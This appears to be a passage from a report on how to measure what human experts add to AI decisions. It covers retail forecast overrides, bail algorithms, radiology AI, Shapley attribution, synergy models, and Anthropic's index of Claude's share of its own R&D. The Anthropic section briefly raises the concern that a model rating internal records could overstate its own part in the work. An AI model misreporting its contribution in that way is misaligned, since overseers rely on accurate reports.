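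A two-week trial can also be too short to show whether a discount was worthwhile. A coat that doesn't sell in February may have to be sold for almost nothing in April, so a manager who clears the stock early could reduce profit during the trial and still raise it over the season. Short trials will usually miss rare disasters too. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that put a textbook on sale for $23 million and offered thousands of products at a penny each, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. If nothing like this happens during a trial, the results won't reflect the expert's ability to stop it.

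### Measuring changes to a forecast

A company can often judge overrides of forecasts without an experiment, because it has both the model's forecast and the expert's adjusted forecast on file. *Forecast value added* is the error before the expert's adjustment minus the error after it. Suppose the model forecasts 100 tubs of yoghurt, the planner raises this to 120 and customers want 112. The model's error was 12 tubs and the planner's was 8, so the forecast value added is 4. If she makes the same change the following week and customers want only 104, the error rises from 4 to 16 and the value added is −12.

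The expert correctly judged both times that the model's forecast was too low. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the size of the model's error, so small errors are hard to correct without overshooting.

Kesavan and colleagues express this condition as an average over many forecasts. Let ε be the model's error (forecast minus demand) and η the merchant's adjustment. If neither changes the average level of the forecasts much, the adjustment changes the average squared error by

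Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The first term is the squared error that the adjustments would add if they were unrelated to the model's errors. The second is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the spare-parts trial, the first term was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. Doubling the covariance gives a total of 2,361 − 4,130, or about −1,768, so the merchants' forecast value added, measured in squared error, was 1,768.

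These figures also show that the merchants' adjustments were, on average, close to the right size. If the company had shrunk every adjustment by multiplying it by a fraction k, the change in squared error would have been k² × 2,361 − k × 4,130. The best k is about 0.87, which would have reduced squared error by 1,806, compared with 1,768 for the full adjustments.

Most planners seem to do worse than these merchants. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analysed 30 million AI forecasts from a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day of 2019. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy. Large increases were often wrong, while large reductions were generally more accurate but less common.

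Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found the same asymmetry in about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners used relevant information missing from the model, and they often appeared to respond to irrelevant cues. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, which suggests that a company can learn from planners' past mistakes while still letting them make adjustments.

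Large reductions may do better than increases because planners need a definite reason to make them, such as a burst pipe, but can raise a forecast out of hope alone. Reductions can also look better than they are, because tills record sales, not demand. If a planner wrongly cuts a forecast from 100 tubs to 60, and the store stocks 60 and sells them all, the records will show a perfect forecast. If the planner wrongly raises it to 140, the error will show up as unsold tubs. Before encouraging more reductions, a retailer should check whether the shelves were empty on the days when reductions looked accurate.

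Whether planners help also depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) compared different degrees of human involvement in forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high.

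Experts can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Sales of a new car part are uncertain to the algorithm because it has no sales history, and a merchant can reduce that uncertainty by phoning a supplier. Tomorrow's yoghurt sales in one store may be uncertain because they depend on the whims of a few hundred people, which a planner can't find out in advance. A planner who responds to every jump in daily sales will mostly be reacting to random variation.

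Better forecasts don't always lead to higher profits either. In the spare-parts trial, adjustments raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although the accuracy gains did not differ significantly. An error of ten units matters much more if it leaves a shop without a profitable part than if it leaves ten cheap ones on the shelf. Forecast value added is easy to calculate, so it makes sense to measure it all the time. A company that wants to know how much profit its planners' overrides add still needs to choose at random which ones to apply.

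### When a decision hides its own outcome

A loan officer never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where outcomes are visible only for some decisions. It makes a simple comparison between an expert and a model impossible, because the model would have approved some of the applicants the expert turned down, and their outcomes are unknown.

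The best-studied example is bail. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial or hold them in jail, often after seeing an algorithm's estimate of the risk. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit a new offence, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. A jailed defendant can do neither, so nobody knows whether jailing them was necessary. Courts also can't randomly choose which of a judge's decisions to carry out, for ethical and legal reasons.

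Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. Cases there went to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The method compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because any judge could reduce misconduct simply by locking more people up. It has three steps, which an invented judge who releases 70% of defendants can illustrate:

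1. Take the 70% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. These are the people whom the algorithm would release. Some judges detained some of them, so their misconduct rate is partly unknown. But suppose that judges who released 80% of this group saw misconduct in 12% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 13%. Extending the line to 100% suggests that the rate would be 14% if everyone in the group went free.
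2. Compare this with the judge's own record. If 17% of the people she released committed misconduct, her decisions were 3 percentage points worse than the algorithm's. Repeat the calculation at the release rate of every other judge.
3. Work out what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for chance in each judge's results.

The judges had all seen the algorithm's recommendations, so the study measures what their judgement added. On average, they raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

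Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to see what set the better judges apart. It imitated judges' release decisions using only recorded information. The better judges were more accurate than the algorithm's imitation of them, so they must have been using information that was not in the records. The other judges were less accurate than their imitations, so whatever they were adding was mostly noise.

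Some of that noise can be explained. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money problems.

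The better judges had similar years of experience, political affiliations and demographic backgrounds to the others, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court would therefore struggle to identify them from their CVs and would have to measure their decisions.

The result depends on extending the line correctly, since nobody released 100% of the group. Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results with other ways of extending it and with several definitions of misconduct. The result also depends on the assumption that judges should aim only to prevent misconduct. In this city the law makes that their only goal, which is a good reason to score them on it, but a judge elsewhere might legitimately consider what would happen to a defendant's children.

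### Randomising the advice instead

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, would see the algorithm's recommendation. Judges there decide whether to release people on a promise to return or require cash bail. A judge made every decision, so the experiment had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

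Two mistakes are possible: releasing someone on a promise who then commits misconduct, and requiring cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Only the first is visible. The trick is that random assignment makes the number of people who would have behaved about the same in both groups, so this unknown number cancels out. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group and N people in each would behave if released on a promise:

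| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise and behaved | 560 | 550 |
| Released on a promise and committed misconduct | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail required needlessly | N − 560 | N − 550 |
| All mistakes | N − 420 | N − 420 |

Nobody knows N, but the totals are equal whatever its value. In this invented example, the recommendation made judges slightly stricter but not more accurate.

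Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, but the data still limit the possible answers. In the 943 real cases without a recommendation, the judge and the algorithm disagreed in 284. In 195 of these, the judge released someone from whom the algorithm would have required cash, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge required cash and the algorithm would not have, so the relevant outcome is unknown. If 40 of the 195 missed their court date, for example, the algorithm would have been right about those 40 and wrong about the other 155, making 115 more mistakes than the judge. Even if it was right about all 89 unknown cases, it would still have made 26 more mistakes overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the tightest limits that the design allows.

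Seeing the algorithm's recommendation had some influence on judges' decisions but did not significantly change how often they were right. Judges disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 25% after seeing it. The algorithm alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges when the researchers scored decisions by missed court dates or by new violent crimes. This was mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

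The two bail studies measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only whether the algorithm or the judges ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. An algorithm could rank people better than most judges and still make worse decisions because its cut-off is too strict. The studies also involved different courts and algorithms, so strictness may not be the whole explanation.

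If strictness is the main problem, Dane County could be less strict and still use the algorithm's ranking. As with the cut-off for loans, the right level of strictness depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the headline comparison gives equal weight to a needless demand for cash bail and a missed violent crime.

### When doctors overrule a scan reader

*Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, is much more favourable to overrides. It reports that radiologists in a study of more than 32,000 scans overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, and that nearly nine in ten of those overrides were right. It argues from this that companies should invest in experienced staff.

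Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports on a study from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. The AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. Over 18 months, the radiologists' reports matched its output for 97.8% of 32,501 scans. Specialist radiologists then reviewed the scans on which they differed and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them. The specialists agreed with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI saw a clot, and in 89.8% of those where only the radiologist did.

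These figures are enough to calculate what the radiologists added, since their accuracy can differ from the AI's only because of scans where they disagreed. They disagreed on 2.2% of scans, and the radiologists were right in 88.7% of those and the AI in 11.3%. This made the radiologists about 1.7 percentage points more accurate over all the scans. The scans that only the radiologists got right included 15% of the confirmed clots, which the AI had missed.

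The size of the radiologists' advantage is less certain than the published figures suggest. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reported an earlier analysis of the same scans, presented at a conference in December 2024. In that analysis, the team counted 708 disagreements and found the AI right in 23% of them, twice the published share. By those figures, the radiologists added about 1.2 points. The two analyses presumably differ because the team classified or judged the disputed scans differently.

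The radiologists had also seen the AI's output before they reported, so the study did not measure how well radiologists perform alone. Without the AI's highlighting, they might have missed some of the clots they found, and they might have found others if the AI had not marked some scans as clear. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who presented the results, said this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy.

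A second study suggests that the radiologists' advantage at Northwell does not hold everywhere. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* applied an AI to scans of 3,316 patients whom radiologists had already assessed. Of the 717 patients with a clot, the AI missed 23 and the radiologists missed 60. The AI also raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that cited only this study could argue just as confidently for trusting the AI.

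### Errors that nobody disputes

Both studies re-examined only the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. That is an efficient way to find out which is more accurate, but it can't show how accurate either is. If both miss a clot, they agree, so nobody looks again and the study counts the scan as clear.

Northwell's radiologists, with the AI's help, reportedly found 99.2% of clots, but that figure excludes any clots that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Suppose that either the radiologist or the AI spotted a clot in 3,000 patients, and that the radiologists found 2,976 of them, or 99.2%. If both missed another 150, about one in 200 of the scans that both called clear, the radiologists would have found 2,976 of 3,150 clots, or 94.5%.

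Shared misses can happen by coincidence, as when a clot is too small for anyone to see, but an AI can also cause them. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI had missed a cancer. On such cases, radiologists without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. When a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the AI did not flag it, the two agree, so nobody reviews a case that would otherwise have been reviewed as a disagreement.

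This makes it hard to interpret changes in how often experts override a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting clots in the lungs. The share of flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Over the period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

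The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become too busy to question it. Stable mortality is reassuring, but it is an imprecise measure of missed or falsely reported clots because most patients survive regardless of the scan result. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would see fewer of them under either explanation. If radiologists copied every answer from the AI, there would be no disagreements to review, and the hospital would find no errors.

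As with the unflagged forecasts, the remedy is to have a reader who has seen neither answer check a random sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. If one in 200 of the scans that both called clear actually shows a clot, a sample of 600 would include three such scans on average, with only a 5% chance of including none. A hospital network with 29,000 scans that both called clear would reread about 2% of them.

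## How to divide a joint gain and measure an expert's part

An expert and an AI system often have the same information, so how much each appears to contribute depends on which one is counted first. Even a complete record of how often they are right, separately and together, is therefore not enough to determine how much of their joint success is due to each.

Suppose a new trial at the grocery chain gives these invented scores, again measured as the percentage of forecasts that land within 10% of actual demand:

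| Who makes the forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rule (repeat last week's sales) | 50 |
| Planners alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 |
| Planners with AI | 80 |

Together, the planners and the AI gain 30 points over the simple rule. If we count the planners first, they add 20 points (70 − 50) and the AI adds the other 10. If we count the AI first, it adds 25 points and the planners add only 5 (80 − 75).

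Both ways of counting are correct. The separate gains of 20 and 25 add up to 45 points, 15 more than the joint gain, because the planners and the AI make many of the same improvements. For example, both would raise the forecast before a bank holiday, and whichever we count first gets the credit.

### Averaging the two orders

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint gain that does not depend on choosing an order. The *Shapley value* is what a participant adds on average over every possible order. With two participants there are only two orders:

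Planners' share = ½ × (70 − 50) + ½ × (80 − 75) = 12.5

AI's share = ½ × (75 − 50) + ½ × (80 − 70) = 17.5

The shares add up to the 30 points gained. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, participants who contribute equally in every combination must get equal shares, and a participant who never changes the result must get nothing. If the same participants produce two separate gains, each one's share of the combined gain must equal the sum of its shares of the two.

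In this example, the rule gives each side the points that only it can add (5 for the planners, 10 for the AI) and splits the 15 points of overlap equally. An equal split is a convention, and people could reasonably dispute it. If the AI learned to handle bank holidays from the planners' past forecasts, the planners might feel entitled to more than half of the overlap.

Now suppose the planners start changing too many good forecasts and the joint score falls to 73.

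| Measure | Joint score 80 | Joint score 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Planners counted first | 20 | 20 |
| Planners counted last | 5 | −2 |
| Planners' Shapley share | 12.5 | 9 |
| AI counted last | 10 | 3 |
| AI's Shapley share | 17.5 | 14 |

The planners' Shapley share is 9 points, even though removing them would raise the score by 2. Half of the weight in that share goes to comparing the planners with the simple rule, which the chain no longer uses once it has the AI. A manager who read that the planners were responsible for 9 of the 23 points gained would probably conclude that they were improving the forecasts.

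The right number therefore depends on the decision. A chain that already has the AI and is deciding whether to keep its planners for accuracy needs the figure for planners counted last, 5 or −2, which is the expert's added value. A chain that has planners and is deciding whether to buy the AI needs the figure for the AI counted last, 10 or 3. In the bad case, it should also consider letting the AI forecast alone, which would gain 5 points instead of 3. If the planners have to stay because someone must be accountable for the orders, the relevant figure is 3.

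A buyer choosing between AI systems should compare joint scores too, because the system that scores best alone may only repeat what the planners know. In an online experiment by Guo and colleagues, people improved more over their unaided results when the AI provided more information that human judgements lacked.

The Shapley share suits a different purpose, such as dividing a bonus between the planning team and the team that runs the AI. Even then, it depends on choices unrelated to anyone's performance. If the simple rule scored 60 instead of 50, the planners' share would fall from 12.5 to 7.5 points, and from 42% to 38% of the total gain. The share also depends on how many participants are counted. Suppose the AI consists of a model and a data feed, each useless without the other. Counting them as two participants raises the planners' share from 12.5 to 15 points, though every forecast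 stays the same. The added value of the expert is 5 points in all of these cases.

### The skill of working with AI

A single score for all the planners can hide large differences between them. Suppose the AI scores 75 alone. One planner scores 70 alone and 80 with the AI, and another scores 64 alone and 84 with it. The first planner forecasts better alone but adds only 5 points to the AI's score, while the second adds 9.

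Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate these two skills with an item-response model, a method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Each question has a difficulty, b, and each person an ability, θ. In the basic version, the chance P of a right answer depends on the difference between them:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

Riedl and Weidmann also estimate the AI's own ability and give each person another ability, κ, for answering with the AI. In simplified form, κ replaces θ when the person has the AI's help. Take someone with θ = 1 and κ = 2.2:

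| Difficulty of the question | Right alone | Right with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 90% | 17 points |
| 2 | 27% | 55% | 28 points |

The AI adds 1.2 units of ability in both rows, but the gain in percentage points is larger on the harder question. If planners used the AI only in difficult weeks, their average raw score with it might be lower than without it, even if it helped every time. Estimating difficulty separately corrects for this.

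Such a model needs data from people and AI answering overlapping sets of questions, alone and together. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, created such a dataset from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. They had people work through exam questions in conversation with a language model, and also recorded how people and models each did alone.

Riedl and Weidmann used data on 667 people solving reasoning problems. Access to GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 23. People with high ability did best overall, but those with lower ability gained the most. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but in this report's terms they are augmentation, because they are measured against people working alone.

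The most useful finding for an employer is that ability alone and ability with AI differ. A model with separate solo and joint abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with a single ability, and the improvement was about five times its standard error. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with a stronger *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and think, did better with AI but not alone. They suggest that these people are better at judging what to tell the AI. This is a correlation, so something related to theory of mind, such as clear writing, may explain it. A chain choosing planners to work with its AI should at least test them with that AI, and should use real forecasts, because skill at solving reasoning problems in a chat window may not carry over.

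### What kind of information produced the gain

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, interpret the same results using information theory. They divide what a person H and an AI A reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red(H, A; Y) + Syn(H, A; Y)

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much H and A together reduce uncertainty about Y. Un(H) is information that only the person has, such as the store manager's knowledge of a burst pipe, and Un(A) is information that only the AI has. Red is information that both have, such as the date of a bank holiday. Syn is information that comes only from combining what the two have. For example, the AI's data may show that product 318 is going on promotion but not what the product is, while a planner knows that 318 is yoghurt but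 hasn't heard about the promotion. Predicting the rise in yoghurt sales requires both facts.

Riedl and Rosas argue by elimination that some of the gain was of this last kind, Syn. They looked at questions the AI had failed to answer alone, reasoning that the AI's unique information about them must be close to zero. People still did better on these questions with the AI than alone, by 0.80 on the model's scale (interval 0.59 to 1.01). On questions that were also too hard for the person, redundant information should be close to zero as well, and the person's solo knowledge could not explain the improvement, which leaves Syn. A direct estimate of the four parts also gave a positive value for Syn.

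The argument is weaker than it looks, because a wrong answer can still contain useful information. An AI might give the right formula but make an arithmetic error, and a person who spots the error gets the answer largely thanks to the AI. Riedl and Rosas would presumably still call this synergy, since they say that knowledge a person already had counts as synergistic if it only came out in conversation with the AI. That definition is consistent, but it makes synergy easier to find. They also point out that people moved from a wrong answer to a right one on 31% to 38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17% to 19% of the easiest. Some of that difference would occur anyway, because people have more wrong answers to correct on hard questions.

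They also claim that people with no theory of mind got no benefit from the AI. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the benefit could have been nearly as large as the 0.80 on the questions the AI failed.

A positive Syn doesn't mean the pair beats the AI. Syn could also be positive in the bad case, where the planners' added value is −2.

Letting each person's benefit from AI vary with question difficulty did not improve the model's predictions, so κ seems to work as a general skill. If that also holds for forecasting, a company could describe each planner's skill with AI by one number. But Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that data on people who each worked with only one AI system can't show whether some people suit some systems better than others, so the number might change when the company replaces its AI system.

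### Tracing who shaped the work

All these methods compare scores from different arrangements. Many organisations never run such comparisons, but they have chat logs, code histories and messages that record who did what.

CoTrace, a method from Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, uses a language model to analyse conversations between a person and an AI. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each of which someone could check. In the retailer's case, the outcome might be a yoghurt forecast for one store, with the requirements "leave out weeks when the shelf was empty" and "give an 80% range". The analysis has four steps:

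1. Find the outcomes in the conversation and split every message into separate actions. Label each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
2. List the requirements, with a history of who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. Decide whether each action influenced each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and give the influence a score.
4. Add up the scores by person and role.

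The contribution of party p to requirement r in role ρ is then

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where I(a → r) is the influence score of an action a, and the sum covers all of p's actions in that role. Indirect influence matters because an AI can prompt an idea without stating it. If the AI draws a chart with a strange dip on Fridays, and the planner then tells it to leave out weeks with empty shelves, she created the requirement but the AI influenced it.

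Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations with chatbots from five companies, including 92 about data analysis. Models made 11% to 26% of the contributions to shaping goals, depending on the type of task, and 96% to 99% of the contributions to executing them. Models rarely set the overall goal, but contributed more as requirements became more specific. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. Of the 30 requirements that Kim and colleagues examined in which the AI had indirectly influenced the user, 60% were reactions to something the AI had produced, such as a draft.

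Agents with more autonomy seemed to shape goals less. In data analysis, models created 47% of the requirements in ordinary chats but only 6% in a separate set of conversations with agents, possibly because CoTrace identifies explicit requirements. An agent that measures trading volume in shares instead of dollars without saying so has made an important choice that may not appear in the conversation.

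The method agreed with manual checks more than 90% of the time. In a study, ten users changed their ratings of their own and the AI's contributions by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale after seeing the analysis of their own conversations. They rated the accuracy of the analysis above 4 out of 5 on average. This suggests that people's unaided impressions of who contributed what are unreliable, but the study was small and the users may have deferred to the software.

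### How much of its own research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied a related idea to a whole company. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

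Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and it was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured. Anthropic produced these figures by using its own models to rate internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model might overstate its own part in a project. It might also have more evidence of that part, because agents write down nearly everything they do, while people decide many things in conversation. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one.

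CoTrace and the index measure different things, so their results for the same task can differ and all be accurate. An AI could be rated as leading a task on Anthropic's scale even though a person supplied the goal and most of the requirements. The same task would count as mostly human work in CoTrace's measure of shaping and almost entirely AI work in its measure of execution.

### Why a share of the work is not a share of the gain

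In the grocery example, the AI might write the first draft of every forecast and all the code, nearly 100% of the work by volume. Its Shapley share of the gain would still be 17.5 of 30 points, or 58%, and removing it would reduce the gain by 10 points.

Counting contributions ignores how much each one matters. In the courier bonus task, two extra facts more than tripled the agents' average score. If a manager had supplied them and the AI had added 38 requirements about file formats and rounding, the manager would have contributed 5% of the requirements but most of the improvement. Records also can't show what would have happened otherwise. If the AI excluded the weeks with empty shelves minutes before the planner would have asked it to, the AI gets credit in the log for a step that would have happened anyway.

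The slowest step can also limit the gain. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share f of a job by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project goes twice as fast, however much of the code the AI writes.

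METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also estimated the gain at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal evidence, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

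If Claude leads a share f = 0.26 of the work and does that part instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.35. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, the speed-up from AI was at least 1.5. Claude's help with the work it does not lead could easily account for the difference. The comparison is rough, because the index may not weight tasks by the time they take, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

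Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### A measurement plan for the forecast team

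The grocery chain can measure its planners' part of the gain directly. Suppose a warning system flags 10,000 forecasts a week, and the team spends 28 hours reviewing only those.

For a random 200 of these forecasts, the planner should enter her own number before seeing the AI's, and the AI should produce its forecast without seeing hers. She then sees the AI's forecast and enters a final one. The software stores all three numbers and last week's sales, so the team can calculate all four scores on the same products. Guo and colleagues' method for estimating the value of a person's information also works best with independent answers. Limiting the procedure to a random sample saves time. The team can also compare the sample with the other forecasts to see whether answering first changes the planners' final accuracy, which the heart-sound trial left uncertain.

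Whenever a planner overrides the AI, she should record why, ideally by choosing a reason from a short list (closure, promotion, competitor, data error, general impression) and adding a sentence. After a few months, the team can calculate the average benefit for each reason. If overrides for store closures help and those based on general impressions do harm, the chain can send closures to the model automatically and discourage the others. This only works if planners record their real reasons. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy, and he warns that people may avoid any system whose logs could reduce the credit they get. A planner who expects to lose her bonus for writing "general impression" will write "promotion" instead, so the chain should keep these records separate from decisions about pay.

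Next, the chain should carry out a random half of the proposed overrides and compare profits, as in the retail trials. Some overrides should not be randomized. If a planner reports that a burst pipe has closed a store, the chain should not send that store a full delivery for the sake of an experiment. The team should record these cases separately, because a trial that leaves out the most obvious corrections will understate how much the planners add.

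### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose the planners override 2% of the forecasts they review, close to the rate at which the Northwell radiologists disagreed with their AI. They could then raise the percentage of accurate forecasts by at most 2 points. To achieve the 5-point gain in the example, they would have to change at least 5% of forecasts.

The number of overrides needed in each half of the trial is

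n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here d is the average difference in profit that the chain wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of profit from one case to another. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If d is £2 and σ is £20, n is about 1,570. The trial needs 3,140 overrides in all. Since overrides occur in 2% of cases, the planners must review 3,140 / 0.02 = 157,000 forecasts, which takes 16 weeks at 10,000 a week.

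It is important to randomise the overrides rather than all the forecasts. If the chain sent half of all forecasts to planners and left the rest to the AI, the same £2 benefit would affect only one forecast in 50, an average of 4p per forecast. Detecting 4p against the same variation would take 7.85 million forecasts, or about 15 years. In general, comparing all cases instead of only the overrides multiplies the number of cases needed by one over the override rate.

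Other choices also change the length of the trial:

| Design | Overrides | Forecasts reviewed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block half of the overrides | 3,140 | 157,000 | 16 |
| Block one in ten | 8,720 | 436,000 | 44 |
| Block half, in groups of ten similar products | 5,970 | 298,000 | 30 |
| Block none, and compare both forecasts with sales | 785 | 39,000 | 4 |

A cautious manager might prefer to block only one override in ten, but this makes the trial nearly three times as long. Keeping close substitutes in the same group also lengthens the trial, because their sales tend to rise and fall together, so each product adds less new evidence. If the correlation within groups of ten is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many overrides.

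The last row is a calculation of forecast value added. It assumes the team wants to detect whether planners' numbers are closer to sales than the AI's in 55% of overrides, rather than the 50% expected by chance. This check is quick but doesn't measure profit, so the chain could use it as an early warning while the profit trial continues.

### Errors, agreements and costs

None of these comparisons measures how many errors the planners miss. To estimate that, the team can plant known errors among the forecasts for review and remove them before anyone places an order. Planting 50 a week would give 200 in four weeks, enough for a reasonable estimate of the hit rate. The planted errors would make up only 0.5% of the forecasts reviewed, so planners would not come to expect errors much more often than usual.

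The team should also audit forecasts that the planners left alone and forecasts that the system never flagged. This is easier than rereading scans because the team can find most large errors a week later by checking actual sales and stock records. If a random sample of n cases contains no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). A clean sample of 300 therefore suggests a rate below 1%. But the chain makes 990,000 unflagged forecasts a week, so a 1% rate would mean 9,900 serious errors. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 990 a week.

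Then the chain should subtract the cost of review. If a planner costs £25 an hour, 28 hours cost £700 a week, or £3.50 for each of the 200 overrides. Suppose the 16-week trial finds that an override raises profit by £2 on average. With 1,570 overrides in each half, the margin of error is about £1.40, so the true benefit is probably between £0.60 and £3.40. The overrides improve the orders, but even £3.40 each wouldn't cover the planners' time. At the £2 average, the planners would have to save at least another £300 a week by handling the emergencies excluded from the trial to break even. The chain might do better to flag fewer forecasts, or to have the planners concentrate on expensive products, where a good override is worth more.

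### Starting again when the model changes

The supplier could replace the model during the sixteen-week trial. The trial would then mix overrides of two different systems, so every record needs the model's version and date. The chain can ask the supplier to keep the old version available until the trial ends. If that isn't possible, the chain should estimate the benefit separately for each version and accept wider margins of error.

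The team can run the new model on stored cases from weeks outside its training data and compare its results with those of the simple rule and the planners' original unaided answers. This gives three of the four scores within a day or so. Only the joint score requires new data, because the planners will see different forecasts and may trust them more or less than before.

Suppose the new AI scores 79 alone, and the planners and the AI together still score 80. The planners' Shapley share falls only from 12.5 to 10.5 points, but their added value falls from 5 points to 1. The chain would then have to recalculate whether that point is worth 28 hours a week.
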